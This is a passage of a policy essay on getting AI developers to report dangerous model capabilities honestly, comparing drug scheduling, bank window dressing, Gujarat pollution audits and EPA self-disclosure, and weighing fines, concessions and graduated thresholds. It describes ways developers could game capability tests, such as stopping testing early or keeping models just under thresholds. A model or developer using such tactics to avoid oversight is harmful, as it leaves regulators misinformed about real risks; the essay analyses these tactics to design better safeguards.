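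Naloxegol and naldemedine treat constipation caused by opioid painkillers. They block the painkillers' effects in the gut, and neither produces an opioid high. AstraZeneca petitioned in 2012 to have naloxegol removed from the controlled-substance schedules, and the DEA removed it four months after the FDA approved it. Samidorphan limits the weight gain caused by an antipsychotic. In a human abuse potential study, recreational opioid users liked samidorphan about as much as a placebo and much less than oxycodone.

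A rule that covers all opium derivatives is easy to apply, as a compute threshold is, but it also covers harmless products. A maker can petition to have the mistake corrected, and these makers could explain why their products were harmless. A chemist can show in a laboratory that a molecule blocks the receptors that opioids activate, which explains why nobody gets high on it. An AI developer can report that its model scored low on a test, but can rarely explain why the model lacks an ability.

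Fenfluramine was a popular diet drug until its makers withdrew it from the US market in 1997 because it damaged some patients' heart valves. Zogenix brought it back in 2020 at lower doses for a severe form of childhood epilepsy. Laboratory animals generally don't take it voluntarily, and there was little evidence that people abused it, so the DEA removed it from the controlled-substance schedules. Removal means only that a drug has little potential for abuse. The risk to the heart remained, and the FDA deals with it separately by requiring heart scans.

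Epidiolex, an epilepsy medicine made from the cannabis compound cannabidiol, left the schedules by a different route. The health department had found that it had very little potential for abuse, but the DEA concluded in 2018 that international treaties required some control and placed it in Schedule V. Three months later Congress removed hemp from the Controlled Substances Act, defining it as cannabis with no more than 0.3 percent THC, the plant's main intoxicating ingredient. GW Pharmaceuticals announced in April 2020 that the DEA no longer considered Epidiolex a controlled substance.

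### Nineteen years of tramadol

Tramadol, an opioid painkiller, went on sale in the United States in 1995 without being scheduled as a controlled substance, which made it attractive to doctors who were worried about stronger opioids. Its maker paid for a monitoring programme run by outside experts, who at first reported low rates of abuse. By 2010 the health department was recommending that it be controlled, and in 2014 the DEA put it in Schedule IV.

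Part of the explanation is how researchers first tested tramadol. In early studies, they injected it into experienced drug users, who felt little. Injection was a reasonable choice because it is the more demanding test for most drugs of abuse. But the liver turns tramadol into a compound that acts much more strongly on opioid receptors, and a swallowed dose passes through the liver before it reaches the rest of the body. In later studies, volunteers who swallowed large doses reported effects like those of other opioids.

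The mistake was a failure of elicitation, and it could have happened without dishonesty by the company or the government. The company also had little financial reason to look for the mistake. If scheduling would have reduced sales by $50 million a year, the company and its generic competitors would have gained a combined $950 million over 19 years because the test used the wrong route.

### Marijuana and the limits of a petition

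The National Organization for the Reform of Marijuana Laws petitioned in 1972 to move marijuana out of Schedule I. After years of litigation over whether officials had to consider the request, the DEA's administrative judge recommended Schedule II in 1988. The head of the DEA rejected the recommendation in 1989, and a federal court upheld the refusal in 1994. The DEA denied a 1995 petition in 2001 and a 2002 petition in 2011. It denied two more in 2016, a decision Chiapperino cites in slides on how a petition can trigger an eight-factor review.

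The petitioners' main obstacle was the term "currently accepted medical use", which the act does not define. Kreit (2026), in *How Marijuana Rescheduling Could Transform the Controlled Substances Act*, writes that the DEA has long interpreted the criteria strictly and that the government is now divided over what they mean. The DEA's older test required roughly the same kind of evidence for marijuana as for a new medicine. No company had much reason to pay for the research, since competitors could sell the same plant, and Schedule I made the research harder.

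In 2023 the health department used a looser test and recommended moving marijuana to Schedule III. The Justice Department proposed the change in May 2024, but the hearing planned for January 2025 never took place. In April 2026 the Justice Department used its power to carry out drug treaties to bypass the ordinary procedure and move some medical marijuana to Schedule III immediately. The order covers products sold under state medical licences and any marijuana medicine the FDA approves, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana* (2026). Other marijuana remains in Schedule I.

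A drug's schedule can greatly affect a seller's taxes. Sellers of drugs in Schedules I and II can't deduct many ordinary expenses on their federal taxes. Suppose a shop has $10 million in sales, pays $6 million for its stock and spends $3 million on rent and wages, leaving a profit of $1 million. At a 21 percent rate, an ordinary shop owes $210,000. A marijuana shop that can't deduct the rent and wages pays tax on $4 million and owes $840,000. Under the order, holders of state medical licences no longer face this rule.

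Whether all marijuana would move to Schedule III was still undecided in November 2026. The DEA's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking (NPRM)* (2026) page has transcripts of 11 days of hearings held that summer. NORML complained in *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing* (2026) that only opponents of the change could take part as outside parties. Angell's *Federal Watchdog Agency Says Drug Scheduling Process Has 'Gaps'* (2026) describes a September GAO report that found gaps in the agencies' written procedures for scheduling drugs. The judge paused the case for several weeks, then admitted the report as evidence but refused to hear more witnesses.

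*DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* (Angell, 2026) reported that the parties had filed their last briefs by 6 November and were waiting for the judge's recommendation. Two weeks later, *Cannabis companies sue DEA over rescheduling requirements* (Angell, 2026) reported a new lawsuit from the industry. More than half a century after the first petition, outsiders can ask for rescheduling but still have no right to a prompt answer.

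### Petitions from critics and rivals

A drug maker has no financial reason to ask for stricter control of its own product, so such requests usually come from someone else. In 1999 a doctor who treated addiction petitioned the DEA to move painkillers combining hydrocodone with other ingredients from Schedule III to the stricter Schedule II. These painkillers were among the most widely prescribed medicines in the country. The health department at first recommended against the change, then recommended it in 2013, and it took effect in October 2014, 15 years after the petition. The petition drew attention to what happened after the drugs went on sale, which a maker can't observe in tests before approval.

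Competitors also take positions on how rival products are scheduled. Insys Therapeutics, which was developing a medicine from synthetic THC, wrote to the DEA in 2011 to oppose looser rules for natural THC. In 2016 it gave $500,000 to a campaign against legalizing marijuana in Arizona. Kratom, a plant with opioid-like effects, is a more recent example. In July 2025 the FDA recommended controls on products containing 7-OH, a concentrated kratom compound, but not on the ordinary leaf. The American Kratom Association, which defends the trade in the leaf, supported the recommendation.

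Neither case was a formal petition by one manufacturer against another, and clear examples of those are hard to find. A rival's request suggests that the label would hurt the product's seller enough for a competitor to spend money on getting it applied, which a self-referral can't show. But the request is weak evidence that the product is dangerous. The FDA had its own evidence that 7-OH acts like an opioid, and leaf sellers would have wanted the controls even without that evidence. Amazon had a similar conflict of interest when it reported its research on Fable 5.

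A petitioner can also hide a financial interest. In 1994 CHADD, a charity for people with attention deficit disorder, joined a petition to move methylphenidate (Ritalin) from Schedule II to Schedule III. The DEA found that the charity had received hundreds of thousands of dollars from Ciba-Geigy, Ritalin's maker. Methylphenidate is still in Schedule II. An AI authority that accepts petitions from outsiders would at least need to ask who funds the petitioners.

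### The breakthrough label

Drug companies seek another FDA label, the breakthrough therapy designation, which Congress created in 2012 for drugs that treat serious conditions. A drug qualifies if early clinical evidence indicates that it may be substantially better than existing treatments on an important measure. The company has to request the designation, and the FDA normally answers within 60 days. If the request is granted, the company gets intensive advice, attention from senior officials and the chance to submit its application in parts.

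The FDA's drug centre has received more than 100 requests in most years and granted roughly four in ten. Applying takes little effort, so it can make sense even when the chance of success is small. A refusal does little harm to a company's reputation, because the FDA keeps requests confidential and companies usually announce only the ones it grants.

The designation requires only modest evidence, but the company still has to show officials clinical data, and making a false statement to the FDA is a crime. This makes the designation harder to inflate than a rating that an AI developer gives its own model. The FDA can also withdraw it. In early 2015 the agency told Merck that it intended to withdraw the designation from a hepatitis C treatment because good competing drugs had reached the market. Withdrawals are much less common than refusals, though, and by the time one happens the company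 may already have received most of the publicity.

The effect of a breakthrough designation on a company's share price is hard to separate from the effect of the trial results behind it. MindMed, which is developing a form of LSD to treat anxiety, announced its designation in March 2024 together with new trial data, and its shares rose sharply. An event study of that day can't show how much of the increase came from the designation. A designation may also be worth more to a small company with one drug than to Merck, because the small company's investors have less other information.

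The evidence that the word "breakthrough" misleads people is better. In a 2016 survey of 692 American doctors by Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues, about half wrongly believed that the designation required strong evidence, such as randomised trials. Asked to choose between two drugs described as otherwise equivalent, 94 percent preferred the one labelled a breakthrough. In a 2015 experiment with members of the public by Tamar Krishnamurti and colleagues, the share who thought a drug was very or completely effective rose from 11 percent when a short description gave only the facts to 25 percent when it also called the drug a breakthrough.

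Both studies used hypothetical drugs, and a doctor with a real patient would have more information. Some of the trust may also be justified. Thomas Hwang and colleagues compared 58 cancer drugs approved between 2012 and 2017. The 25 breakthrough drugs typically took 5.2 years to reach approval, versus 7.1 years for the others. They also delayed disease progression for longer on average, but the difference was not statistically significant, and response rates were similar in the two groups. A "Critical" rating could similarly mislead customers if they read a measure of cyber danger as a measure of general quality.

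A drug can be designated a breakthrough therapy and a controlled substance at the same time. Zogenix obtained a breakthrough designation for fenfluramine in 2018, while the drug was still in Schedule IV. There was strong evidence that fenfluramine reduced seizures and little evidence that people enjoyed taking it. Both findings helped Zogenix, and the company could present them honestly.

The two aims are harder to reconcile when the benefit is a change in mood. In 2017, the FDA gave MDMA (ecstasy), a Schedule I drug, a breakthrough designation for treating post-traumatic stress disorder alongside therapy. When its developer, Lykos Therapeutics, applied for approval, FDA reviewers objected in 2024 that the trials had not systematically recorded effects that investigators considered positive, such as euphoria. They needed those records to judge how likely people were to abuse the drug. The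 FDA declined to approve the drug that August, mainly because it wanted another trial of its safety and effectiveness.

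## What firms do when they measure their own risk

The FDA sees a drug maker's raw data, but there is little quantitative evidence of how much makers slant their own abuse studies. Researchers know more about banks and polluting factories because they could compare the figure a firm reported with a second one, such as a bank's later losses or a repeat measurement at the same chimney.

### Global banks at the end of the year

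FSOC debated each insurer separately, but bank regulators generally use a formula to decide which of the world's largest banks are systemically important. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group of regulators, gives each bank a yearly score, which is roughly its share of the largest banks' total activity in hundredths of a percentage point. A bank that scores at least 130, or 1.3 percent, becomes a global systemically important bank and needs extra capital, which is shareholders' money that can absorb losses. The extra requirement starts at 1 percent of the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total that counts riskier assets more heavily. It rises by at least half a percentage point at a score of 230 and again at every further 100 points.

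A bank with €1 trillion in risk-weighted assets needs another €5 billion of capital if its score crosses one of these lines by rising from 229 to 230. If capital costs the bank 5 percentage points a year more than borrowing, the extra capital costs €250 million a year. Almost 87 percent of the score comes from the bank's position on the last day of its financial year, so a bank can let contracts lapse in December, report a smaller balance sheet and expand again in January. Regulators call this window dressing, though the reported figures are accurate for that day.

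*Is window dressing by banks systemically important?* (Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik, 2021) studied 166 EU banks from late 2014 to early 2020. Regulators calculate banks' systemic importance scores only once a year, so the paper estimated scores for the other quarters from similar items in each bank's accounts. It found up to 13 banks whose year-end scores spared them stricter treatment in at least one year. Three would otherwise have joined the list of global systemically important banks, and ten would have needed more capital. The total saving was about €31 billion in capital. At year-end, scores fell by nearly 20 points on average at the global banks, compared with about 5 at ordinary banks, and a few fell by more than 70. Several banks fell below the same threshold year after year.

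Markus Behn and co-authors had already found the pattern in a sample about half as large. In that study, according to Garcia and colleagues, the global banks' scores fell by around 12 points relative to those of smaller banks.

The pattern is more certain than the count of 13. A bank's score depends partly on its rivals' activity, and the researchers had no quarterly figures for banks outside the EU. They therefore tried a harsh assumption, that the world total shrank by 15 percent at year-end. When they also estimated the year-end scores the same way as the others, the count fell to five.

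A year-end dip can also occur because customers want less business over the holidays or because some taxes and levies depend on year-end accounts. To separate these causes from the effect of the scores, Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, used figures for 70 of the world's largest banks from 2010 to 2022. This let them compare what banks did before and after the extra capital requirements began in 2016. They compared 15 banks that were usually within 40 points below a line with 55 that were above one or far from it.

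A holiday slowdown should affect both groups. Before 2016, both reduced their derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate) by about 5 percent at year-end. By 2019, the first group's reduction had grown to more than 20 percent, while the second group's had stayed about the same. Banks that cut the most also tended to end up just below a threshold.

After adjusting for differences in size, business and country, Naylor and colleagues estimate that the rules added 8 percentage points to the year-end reduction at banks just below a threshold. This amounts to about €30 trillion of contracts a year, or half of the total year-end fall. The €30 trillion is the amount the contracts refer to, which is far more than the banks could lose on them. It may also be too high, because the formula printed in the paper gives 20 percent for a fall from 100 to 90. The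 difference between the groups was not statistically significant in 2020 or 2021, and the evidence for repos, a kind of short-term secured loan, was weaker throughout.

Banks just above a threshold cut their measured risk less than banks just below it. Naylor and colleagues suggest that the higher banks expected supervisors to move them back up if they fell below the threshold. Supervisors can override the formula in this way, much as the European Commission can designate an AI model that is below the compute threshold.

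### Measuring on more than one day

Averaging makes window dressing much harder. Suppose a bank has a score of 240 all year and wants to report less than 230. If regulators measure it once, it has to cut its score by just over 10 points for one day. If they average twelve monthly scores and the bank shrinks in only one month, it has to get below 120 that month, half its normal score. Garcia and colleagues cite research on American banks in the 1970s and 1980s, which largely stopped window dressing their capital ratios after regulators made more use of quarterly averages.

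In 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed using averages for several of the measures it now takes on a single date. It would also narrow the score bands, according to the Federal Register, so that a bank would gain less by staying just below a threshold. SIFMA's *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rule*, a response from the securities industry, asks for monthly instead of daily averages of derivatives. It argues that daily figures would count temporary build-ups between the periodic rounds in which banks cancel offsetting contracts. That is a fair point, but if the monthly figures came from known dates, a bank could reduce its derivatives just before each one. The rule was close to completion but not final on 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

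An AI developer could do something similar by submitting a model for testing and giving it better tools after the authority has decided. The model would really have been weaker when tested. Officials who tested it again a few months later would catch the change.

### Trading losses and the banks' own forecasts

Banks have more freedom when the reported figure comes from their own model. For the shares, bonds and other assets that a bank trades, regulators rely on value at risk. If a bank reports a one-day value at risk of $10 million at 99 percent confidence, it expects to lose more than that on only one trading day in 100. The bank must normally hold capital equal to three times the ten-day version of this figure, so a lower forecast immediately reduces the capital it needs.

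The forecast can be checked against the bank's actual results. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a bank that forecasts honestly and accurately should lose more than its forecast about 0.63 times a quarter, whether its trading is cautious or reckless. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) counts these events, called exceptions, at some of the largest American, European and Canadian financial institutions between 2002 and 2013. Its data has 497 observations, each covering one bank in one quarter.

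The average was 0.54 exceptions, but it rose from 0.09 before 2007 to 1.52 during the crisis years of 2007 to 2009. Exceptions were also more common at banks short of capital. When a bank's capital at the start of a quarter was one standard deviation lower, it had 1.17 more exceptions during that quarter, an increase of about twice the average. These banks had the most to gain from a low forecast, because raising new capital was hardest for them.

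A crisis can make even honestly built models fail, because they are based on data from calmer years. To allow for this, Begley and colleagues compared banks with each other within the same quarter and each bank with its own record. These comparisons don't rule out the possibility that a bank's model gets worse at the same time as the bank loses capital.

The penalties offer a way to test this objection. A bank with five or more exceptions in a year faces closer scrutiny and a higher capital requirement. It therefore has a strong reason to report carefully after its fourth exception, but less reason after its fifth, because much of the penalty already applies. Banks just over the line had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just under it. Differences in modelling skill probably don't explain so large a gap, though a fifth exception may indicate a slightly worse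 model.

The penalty is also small. At ten exceptions, the multiplier rises from three to its maximum of four. Suppose a bank's true value at risk is $100 million, so an honest report would require $300 million in capital. If the bank reports $70 million, it needs only $210 million. With normally distributed losses, it should then have about 13 exceptions a year, enough for the maximum multiplier. But four times $70 million is $280 million, so even after regulators catch the bank, it needs less capital than if it had reported honestly. Regulators can impose other penalties, but the multiplier alone cannot deter a bank that understates its risk by more than a quarter.

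### German loans under two sets of rules

In ordinary lending, a default may come years after the bank makes its forecast. Researchers got a quicker comparison when Germany introduced new capital rules in 2007. Large banks could start using their own estimates of each borrower's chance of default to set their capital requirements, once supervisors had approved the model for each group of loans. For several years, a bank's capital requirements therefore depended on its own estimates for only some of its loans.

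Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used central bank loan records up to 2012 to compare large banks' estimates of the chance that the same firm would default within a year. Only some of these estimates affected the bank's capital requirement. The estimates for a given firm should have been about the same, because they were not meant to depend on the terms of each loan. On average, they were 22 to 29 percent lower where they set the capital requirement. At a typical level of risk, this reduced the required capital by about 12.5 to 17.5 percent.

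An honest error in forecasting the German economy would have affected both estimates. Banks also charged at least as much interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests that the people who set the prices knew about the risk. The understatement was largest at banks with little capital and for borrowers where a small change in the estimate saved the most capital. Behn and colleagues calculate that the banks would have needed €34.7 billion, or 76 percent, more capital for these loans if regulators had used actual default rates.

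It is less clear that anyone at the banks deliberately changed a number. Risk estimates for existing loans did not change significantly when those loans moved to the new rules. Most of the extra error came from loans that banks made after the reform. A bank can produce this result by trying several reasonable models and keeping the one that lets it hold the least capital, without any employee reporting a figure they believe is false. AI developers have the same opportunity when they choose among reasonable ways to test a model.

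Evidence from American banks is similar. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, studied loans that several banks had made jointly, with each bank reporting its own estimate of the risk. Banks with less capital reported lower risk on these loans, especially when the loans were large, risky or hard for outsiders to assess. Their estimates also explained loan prices less well.

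The German reform was meant to match capital more closely to risk, but in one respect it did the opposite. Only large banks could afford the approved models, and they expanded their lending by about 9 percent relative to banks that kept the simpler rules. A detailed measure that firms can influence may be worse than a crude one outside their control, which is a reason to keep compute thresholds alongside capability tests, even though compute is a poor guide to what a model can do.

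### Factory auditors in Gujarat

Hiring an outside auditor does not help much if the firm chooses and pays the auditor. The Indian state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to have yearly pollution audits on these terms. An auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client to a more lenient auditor.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly assigned about half the plants to a new system and left the rest under the old one.

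| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | Random assignment |
| Who paid | The plant | A common pool |
| Fee | Whatever the two sides agreed | Fixed in advance |
| Repeat measurements | No effect on the auditor | The regulator could use them to judge the auditor |

Soon after the audit, independent engineers visited a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' readings at the same place. In the second year, auditors in the new system also earned more if their reports were close to the engineers' readings.

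Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. According to the engineers' readings, the true figure was 59 percent. The auditors' false readings clustered just below the limit, whereas faulty instruments would have produced some readings that were too high and others that were too low. Many auditors had probably not taken a proper reading at all, since a plant that wanted only a certificate had no reason to pay for one.

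Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The researchers had assigned plants to the two systems at random, so the difference is unlikely to be explained by one group having dirtier plants or harder measurements. Better reporting also led the plants to cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system, and the dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction.

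That is a modest improvement, but it goes beyond the reports themselves. A plant that can buy a clean report has little reason to spend money on filters. Once the report is accurate, the regulator can act on it, and some plants would rather reduce their pollution than take that risk.

The experiment changed several things at once, so Duflo and colleagues could not fully separate the effect of random assignment from those of the fixed fee and the rechecks. An authority that copied only one of these changes might get a much weaker result. For instance, paying auditors from a common pool removes their reason to please the plant but doesn't give them a reason to actually measure its emissions.

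### Companies that report their own violations

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tries to encourage honest reporting by reducing penalties for companies that disclose their own violations. Under its Audit Policy, which dates from the 1990s, a company that discovers a violation, reports it promptly and corrects it can avoid most or all of the penalty for the seriousness of the offence, though it may still have to pay back whatever it saved by breaking the rule. If a fine would have been $200,000 for seriousness and $50,000 for those savings, a company that meets all the conditions might pay only the $50,000. NMFRC's *Looking for Trouble?*, a guide for metal finishers, notes that the policy is a formal EPA statement, not a law.

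Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, examined whether companies that report their own violations look for problems and fix them or are trying to make a good impression. Regulators treated disclosure as a sign of good management and moved inspections and enforcement elsewhere. This seems to have been justified on average, because companies that disclosed violations and promised to police themselves went on to comply better and pollute less.

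In a 2008 version of the study, Toffel and Short found that abnormal events that released toxic pollution became less frequent at facilities that had committed to self-policing and had a clean record. They found no evidence of a decline at facilities with a history of problems, so regulators who relaxed their scrutiny of those facilities had little evidence of any benefit.

Companies decide for themselves whether to disclose, so those that did, unlike the plants in Gujarat, may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers could not see. For example, a new manager who cares about pollution might both report an old violation and prevent new ones. Disclosure would then still help a regulator identify good companies, but paying more companies to disclose would not make them cleaner.

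Sceptics reply that companies use the policy mostly to report small offences. Self-reported violations are more likely to concern missing or late paperwork than actual emissions, and large companies use the policy more than small ones. Companies have more reason not to report a serious violation, because it can be expensive to correct and can lead to lawsuits that the EPA's leniency does not prevent. But the comparison with violations that inspectors find is not entirely fair, because inspectors look for serious offences and paperwork errors are probably much more common.

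Researchers also disagree about whether enforcement makes companies more willing to report their own violations. Some find that companies do so mainly when they fear that inspectors will catch them. An early study of the Audit Policy found no evidence that inspections or enforcement actions increased its use. If companies do report mainly out of fear of being caught, a regulator cannot save much money by replacing inspections with self-reports, because fewer companies would then report.

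The sceptics' point matters for AI because an authority might reward a developer for openness in general. A developer could earn a reputation for candour by promptly reporting a dozen minor ways round its safeguards, yet leave out the one test it stopped early. If the authority counted disclosures, that developer would look more honest than a rival that had reported a single serious capability.

### What AI testers can borrow

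Trading banks record a profit or loss every day. If a bank's 99 percent forecast is accurate, it has only about a 0.03 percent chance of ten or more exceptions in a year of 250 trading days. A regulator who sees ten can therefore be fairly sure the forecast is wrong without understanding the bank's model. Dangerous capabilities don't produce a comparable record. If a developer stops testing early and reports that its model can't build a working attack, users may never try to build one with it, and a criminal who succeeds will not tell anyone. The authority could go for years without evidence that the report was wrong.

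Rechecking is also less conclusive in AI. An engineer with a working instrument can establish that a chimney's emissions are low at that moment, but a second tester who gets a low score from an AI model shows only that the model did not succeed with those tools in that time. If neither the developer nor the second tester tries hard to elicit the model's capabilities, their results will agree and look like confirmation. A high second score is more informative, but it doesn't prove that the developer lied, since testing methods may have improved in the meantime.

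The German method is easier to apply to AI, because it compares two estimates of the same thing and doesn't require the true answer. A developer also judges its model's abilities when it sets prices, advises customers and decides which work to give the model. An authority could compare those judgements with the ones in the safety report. If a developer tells security firms that its model completes 90 percent of one kind of task and tells the authority that it completes 60 percent, it should have to explain the difference. It may have a good explanation, such as different safeguards on the two versions. It may also have exaggerated to its customers, so the gap would show that one of the figures needs checking, but not which one.

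Looking for scores just below a threshold will be harder. Garcia and colleagues studied 166 banks over more than five years, while only a few companies train frontier models and each releases a handful a year. Where the threshold is secret, as in the United States, outsiders don't know where to look. The NSA knows the threshold and could examine the scores that developers submit, but it would need many more models to distinguish a pattern from chance.

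An AI authority could copy Gujarat's rules on who chooses and pays the auditor with few changes, though it would have fewer qualified testers to choose from. The bonus for accuracy would need more thought. In Gujarat, an auditor earned it by matching a reliable measurement. An AI tester who earned it by matching a second tester's score would have no reason to keep testing once the two agreed, even if a few more hours would have produced a working attack.

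## Rules that make self-referral honest

Firms in AI, finance, medicine and industry have supplied evidence about the dangers they pose. In most cases a high-risk label would have cost them money, so the label's net value to them, v, was negative.

| Case | Who measures | Who decides | Sign of v | What firms did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US covered frontier model | Government agencies | NSA director | Mixed | No public record |
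| Export controls on Fable 5 | Amazon and Anthropic | Commerce Department | Negative | Anthropic called the flaws minor |
| OpenAI's Critical rating | OpenAI | OpenAI | Negative, then positive | Outside tests later supported the rating |
| EU systemic-risk model | Developer | Developer's notice or the Commission | Mostly negative | Little documented avoidance |
| California frontier developer | Developer | Nobody, the law applies automatically | Probably negative | Some frontier models fell below the threshold, with no sign of intent |
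| Systemically important insurers and lenders | Auditors and regulators | FSOC | Negative | Lawsuits, lobbying and shrinking |
| Controlled drugs | Drug maker | DEA, bound by health officials' advice | Negative | Tramadol's early tests missed its effects when swallowed |
| Breakthrough drugs | Drug maker | FDA | Positive | About six in ten requests failed |
| Global banks' size | Bank, on one day | Regulators' formula | Negative | Balance sheets shrank in December |
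| Banks' loan models | Bank | Regulators' formula | Negative | Risk estimates came out 22 to 29 percent lower where they set capital |
| Gujarat's factories | Auditors hired by the plants | State regulator | Negative | Auditors put 7 percent over the limit, when 59 percent were |

Banks and factories produced low readings when they controlled the measurement and a high reading would have been expensive. The insurers and the lender GE Capital couldn't do this because outsiders checked their accounts. Instead, MetLife fought the label in court, and GE Capital sold many of the businesses that had earned it the label. The AI cases show the least distortion, but this is only weakly reassuring because researchers caught the banks and factories by finding a second measurement, and few AI ratings have one. AI developers also disagree more about whether they want the label, and OpenAI's interest in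 it probably changed within a month. A rule that only punishes developers for hiding danger would do nothing about one that wants to look dangerous.

### Lighter treatment for developers that come forward

In 1994 the legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell worked out how a government can persuade offenders to report themselves without weakening deterrence. Suppose a polluter has a one-in-five chance of paying a $100,000 fine, so it expects to pay $20,000 on average. If the government offers a fine of slightly under $20,000 to anyone who confesses, the polluter should confess. Polluting still costs about as much as before, and the government no longer has to investigate those who confess.

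For an AI developer, the price of confessing is the label. Take a developer that would lose $60 million from designation and has a 20 percent chance of being caught if it hides, with a fine of $100 million. Hiding costs it 0.2 × ($60 million + $100 million), or $32 million on average, while referring its model costs $60 million. The authority therefore has to offer a concession worth at least $28 million. The general formula is:

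**concession ≥ |v|(1 − p) − pF**

The authority has to be careful about which burdens it reduces, because much of the cost of designation pays for safeguards. Reducing a polluter's fine, by contrast, does no extra damage. If securing the model would cost the developer $70 million and waiting would cost it $30 million, the authority can shorten the wait and leave the safeguards unchanged.

Self-referrals also free testers to examine other models. Suppose an authority can thoroughly test two models out of ten, and a thorough test always finds a hidden danger. The chance of detection is 20 percent. If six developers refer themselves, the authority can test two of the remaining four, which raises the chance to 50 percent and cuts the fine needed to deter the $60 million developer from $240 million to $60 million.

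A discount rewards developers for reporting what they know, but gives them little reason to find out more. The EPA's Audit Policy offers a similar discount, and its critics say companies use it mostly for small offences. A concession can also lead developers to exaggerate. Suppose a developer would gain $40 million and lose $50 million from having a model labelled dangerous. A $28 million concession would turn that $10 million net loss into an $18 million gain, giving the developer a reason to refer a model that does not qualify.

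### Fines that grow with the deception

At a 20 percent chance of detection, a fine deters hiding only if it is at least four times what the developer would lose from designation. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is therefore enough only when designation would cost the developer $250,000 or less. The EU can fine a company up to 3 percent of its turnover. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, that is $300 million, which is enough when designation would cost up to $75 million.

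A fine that grows each day would be a stronger deterrent. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that members of Congress proposed the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation for each day the violation continues. If a court decided that a false safety report is a violation for as long as it stays online, a developer that hid the truth for a year could owe $365 million. This would deter a developer that stood to lose up to about $91 million, and would take back some of the profit from a long deception.

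Proving the deception would be harder, because the bill forbids a developer to "knowingly" make an inaccurate statement or convey a false impression in these reports, and excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that tested its model for one day can truthfully report that it found nothing. A regulator could avoid arguing about what the company knew by specifying the tests and their length, and fining any company that skipped them.

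Large fines also do not work against companies that cannot pay them. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, proposes that the law require developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialised mutual insurer covering a few major companies. An insurer would have an unusually good reason to test thoroughly, because it would have to pay if it missed a danger. Trout works for an AI underwriting company, but acknowledges that insurers have sometimes underpriced risk to win customers or encouraged them to hide information. The proposal would bar pure captives (insurers owned by the company they cover) because their incentives would be much the same as the developer's.

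### Steps instead of a cliff

Developers have most reason to hide a model that is barely over a threshold, because all the duties apply at once and tests are least likely to catch it. Suppose the authority replaces a single $60 million burden with ten steps of $6 million, spread over a range of ability. If tests have about a 5 percent chance of detecting a model just over a line, the fine needed to deter hiding it falls from nearly $1.2 billion to about $117 million. A developer could still try to avoid the full $60 million, but it would have to hide much more ability.

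Graduated steps reduce the temptation but don't remove it. Global banks face several thresholds, each with a modest increase in required capital, and they still shrink their balance sheets in December. Having ten levels would also require tests precise enough to distinguish them, and OpenAI admitted that setting even one threshold for each of its new biology tests was difficult.

The FRONTIER Act uses three tiers based on the developer's size.

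| Developer | Size over the previous three years | Main added duty |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | A public report on each new frontier model |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | A safety framework and a yearly outside audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed organisation |

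A company can't easily hide its revenue, so a revenue threshold is harder to cheat than a capability threshold. It also spares small companies costs they could not afford. But a small company with a very dangerous model would have the lightest duties.

All three tiers apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, dangerous models could therefore fall outside the bill. De Mooy argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that any such threshold should serve only as a screen, alongside tests for dangerous capabilities and checks for important changes after training. A developer would gain less by staying just under the threshold if officials could still test its model.

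### Paying for safeguards instead of danger

A developer that wants the label usually wants the publicity, customers or contracts that come with it. An authority can make the label less valuable by offering some of these benefits to any developer that demonstrates good safeguards, whatever its model's danger rating.

Suppose designation would bring an exaggerator $160 million in benefits and $100 million in burdens. The authority then makes $130 million of the benefits available to any developer that passes a safeguards test, and passing costs $80 million. The developer can now gain a net $50 million without claiming that its model is dangerous. Adding the label would bring another $30 million in benefits and $20 million in burdens, so v falls from $60 million to $10 million.

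Rewarding safeguards does little to influence a developer that wants to hide its model's dangerous abilities. If good safeguards cost the developer $80 million and bring in only $30 million in business, it will not adopt them voluntarily, and it will still try to avoid a label that makes them compulsory. Rewards for safeguards must therefore be combined with a penalty for hiding abilities. Safeguards are also harder to judge than abilities, because a filter that stops known attacks may fail against a new one.

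Executive Order 14409 still rewards developers for having a model designated dangerous, because early access for "trusted partners" comes only with a covered model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends that the government publish criteria for these partners based on what they do. Developers would then be less able to use early access as a favour to valued customers, so they would have slightly less reason to exaggerate a model's danger.

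The FRONTIER Act would also require assessors to judge safeguards, and would count them as adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer could meet that test by making its model safer, or try to meet it by exaggerating the model's benefits, so the assessor would need evidence of both safety and benefits.

### Testers the developer neither picks nor pays

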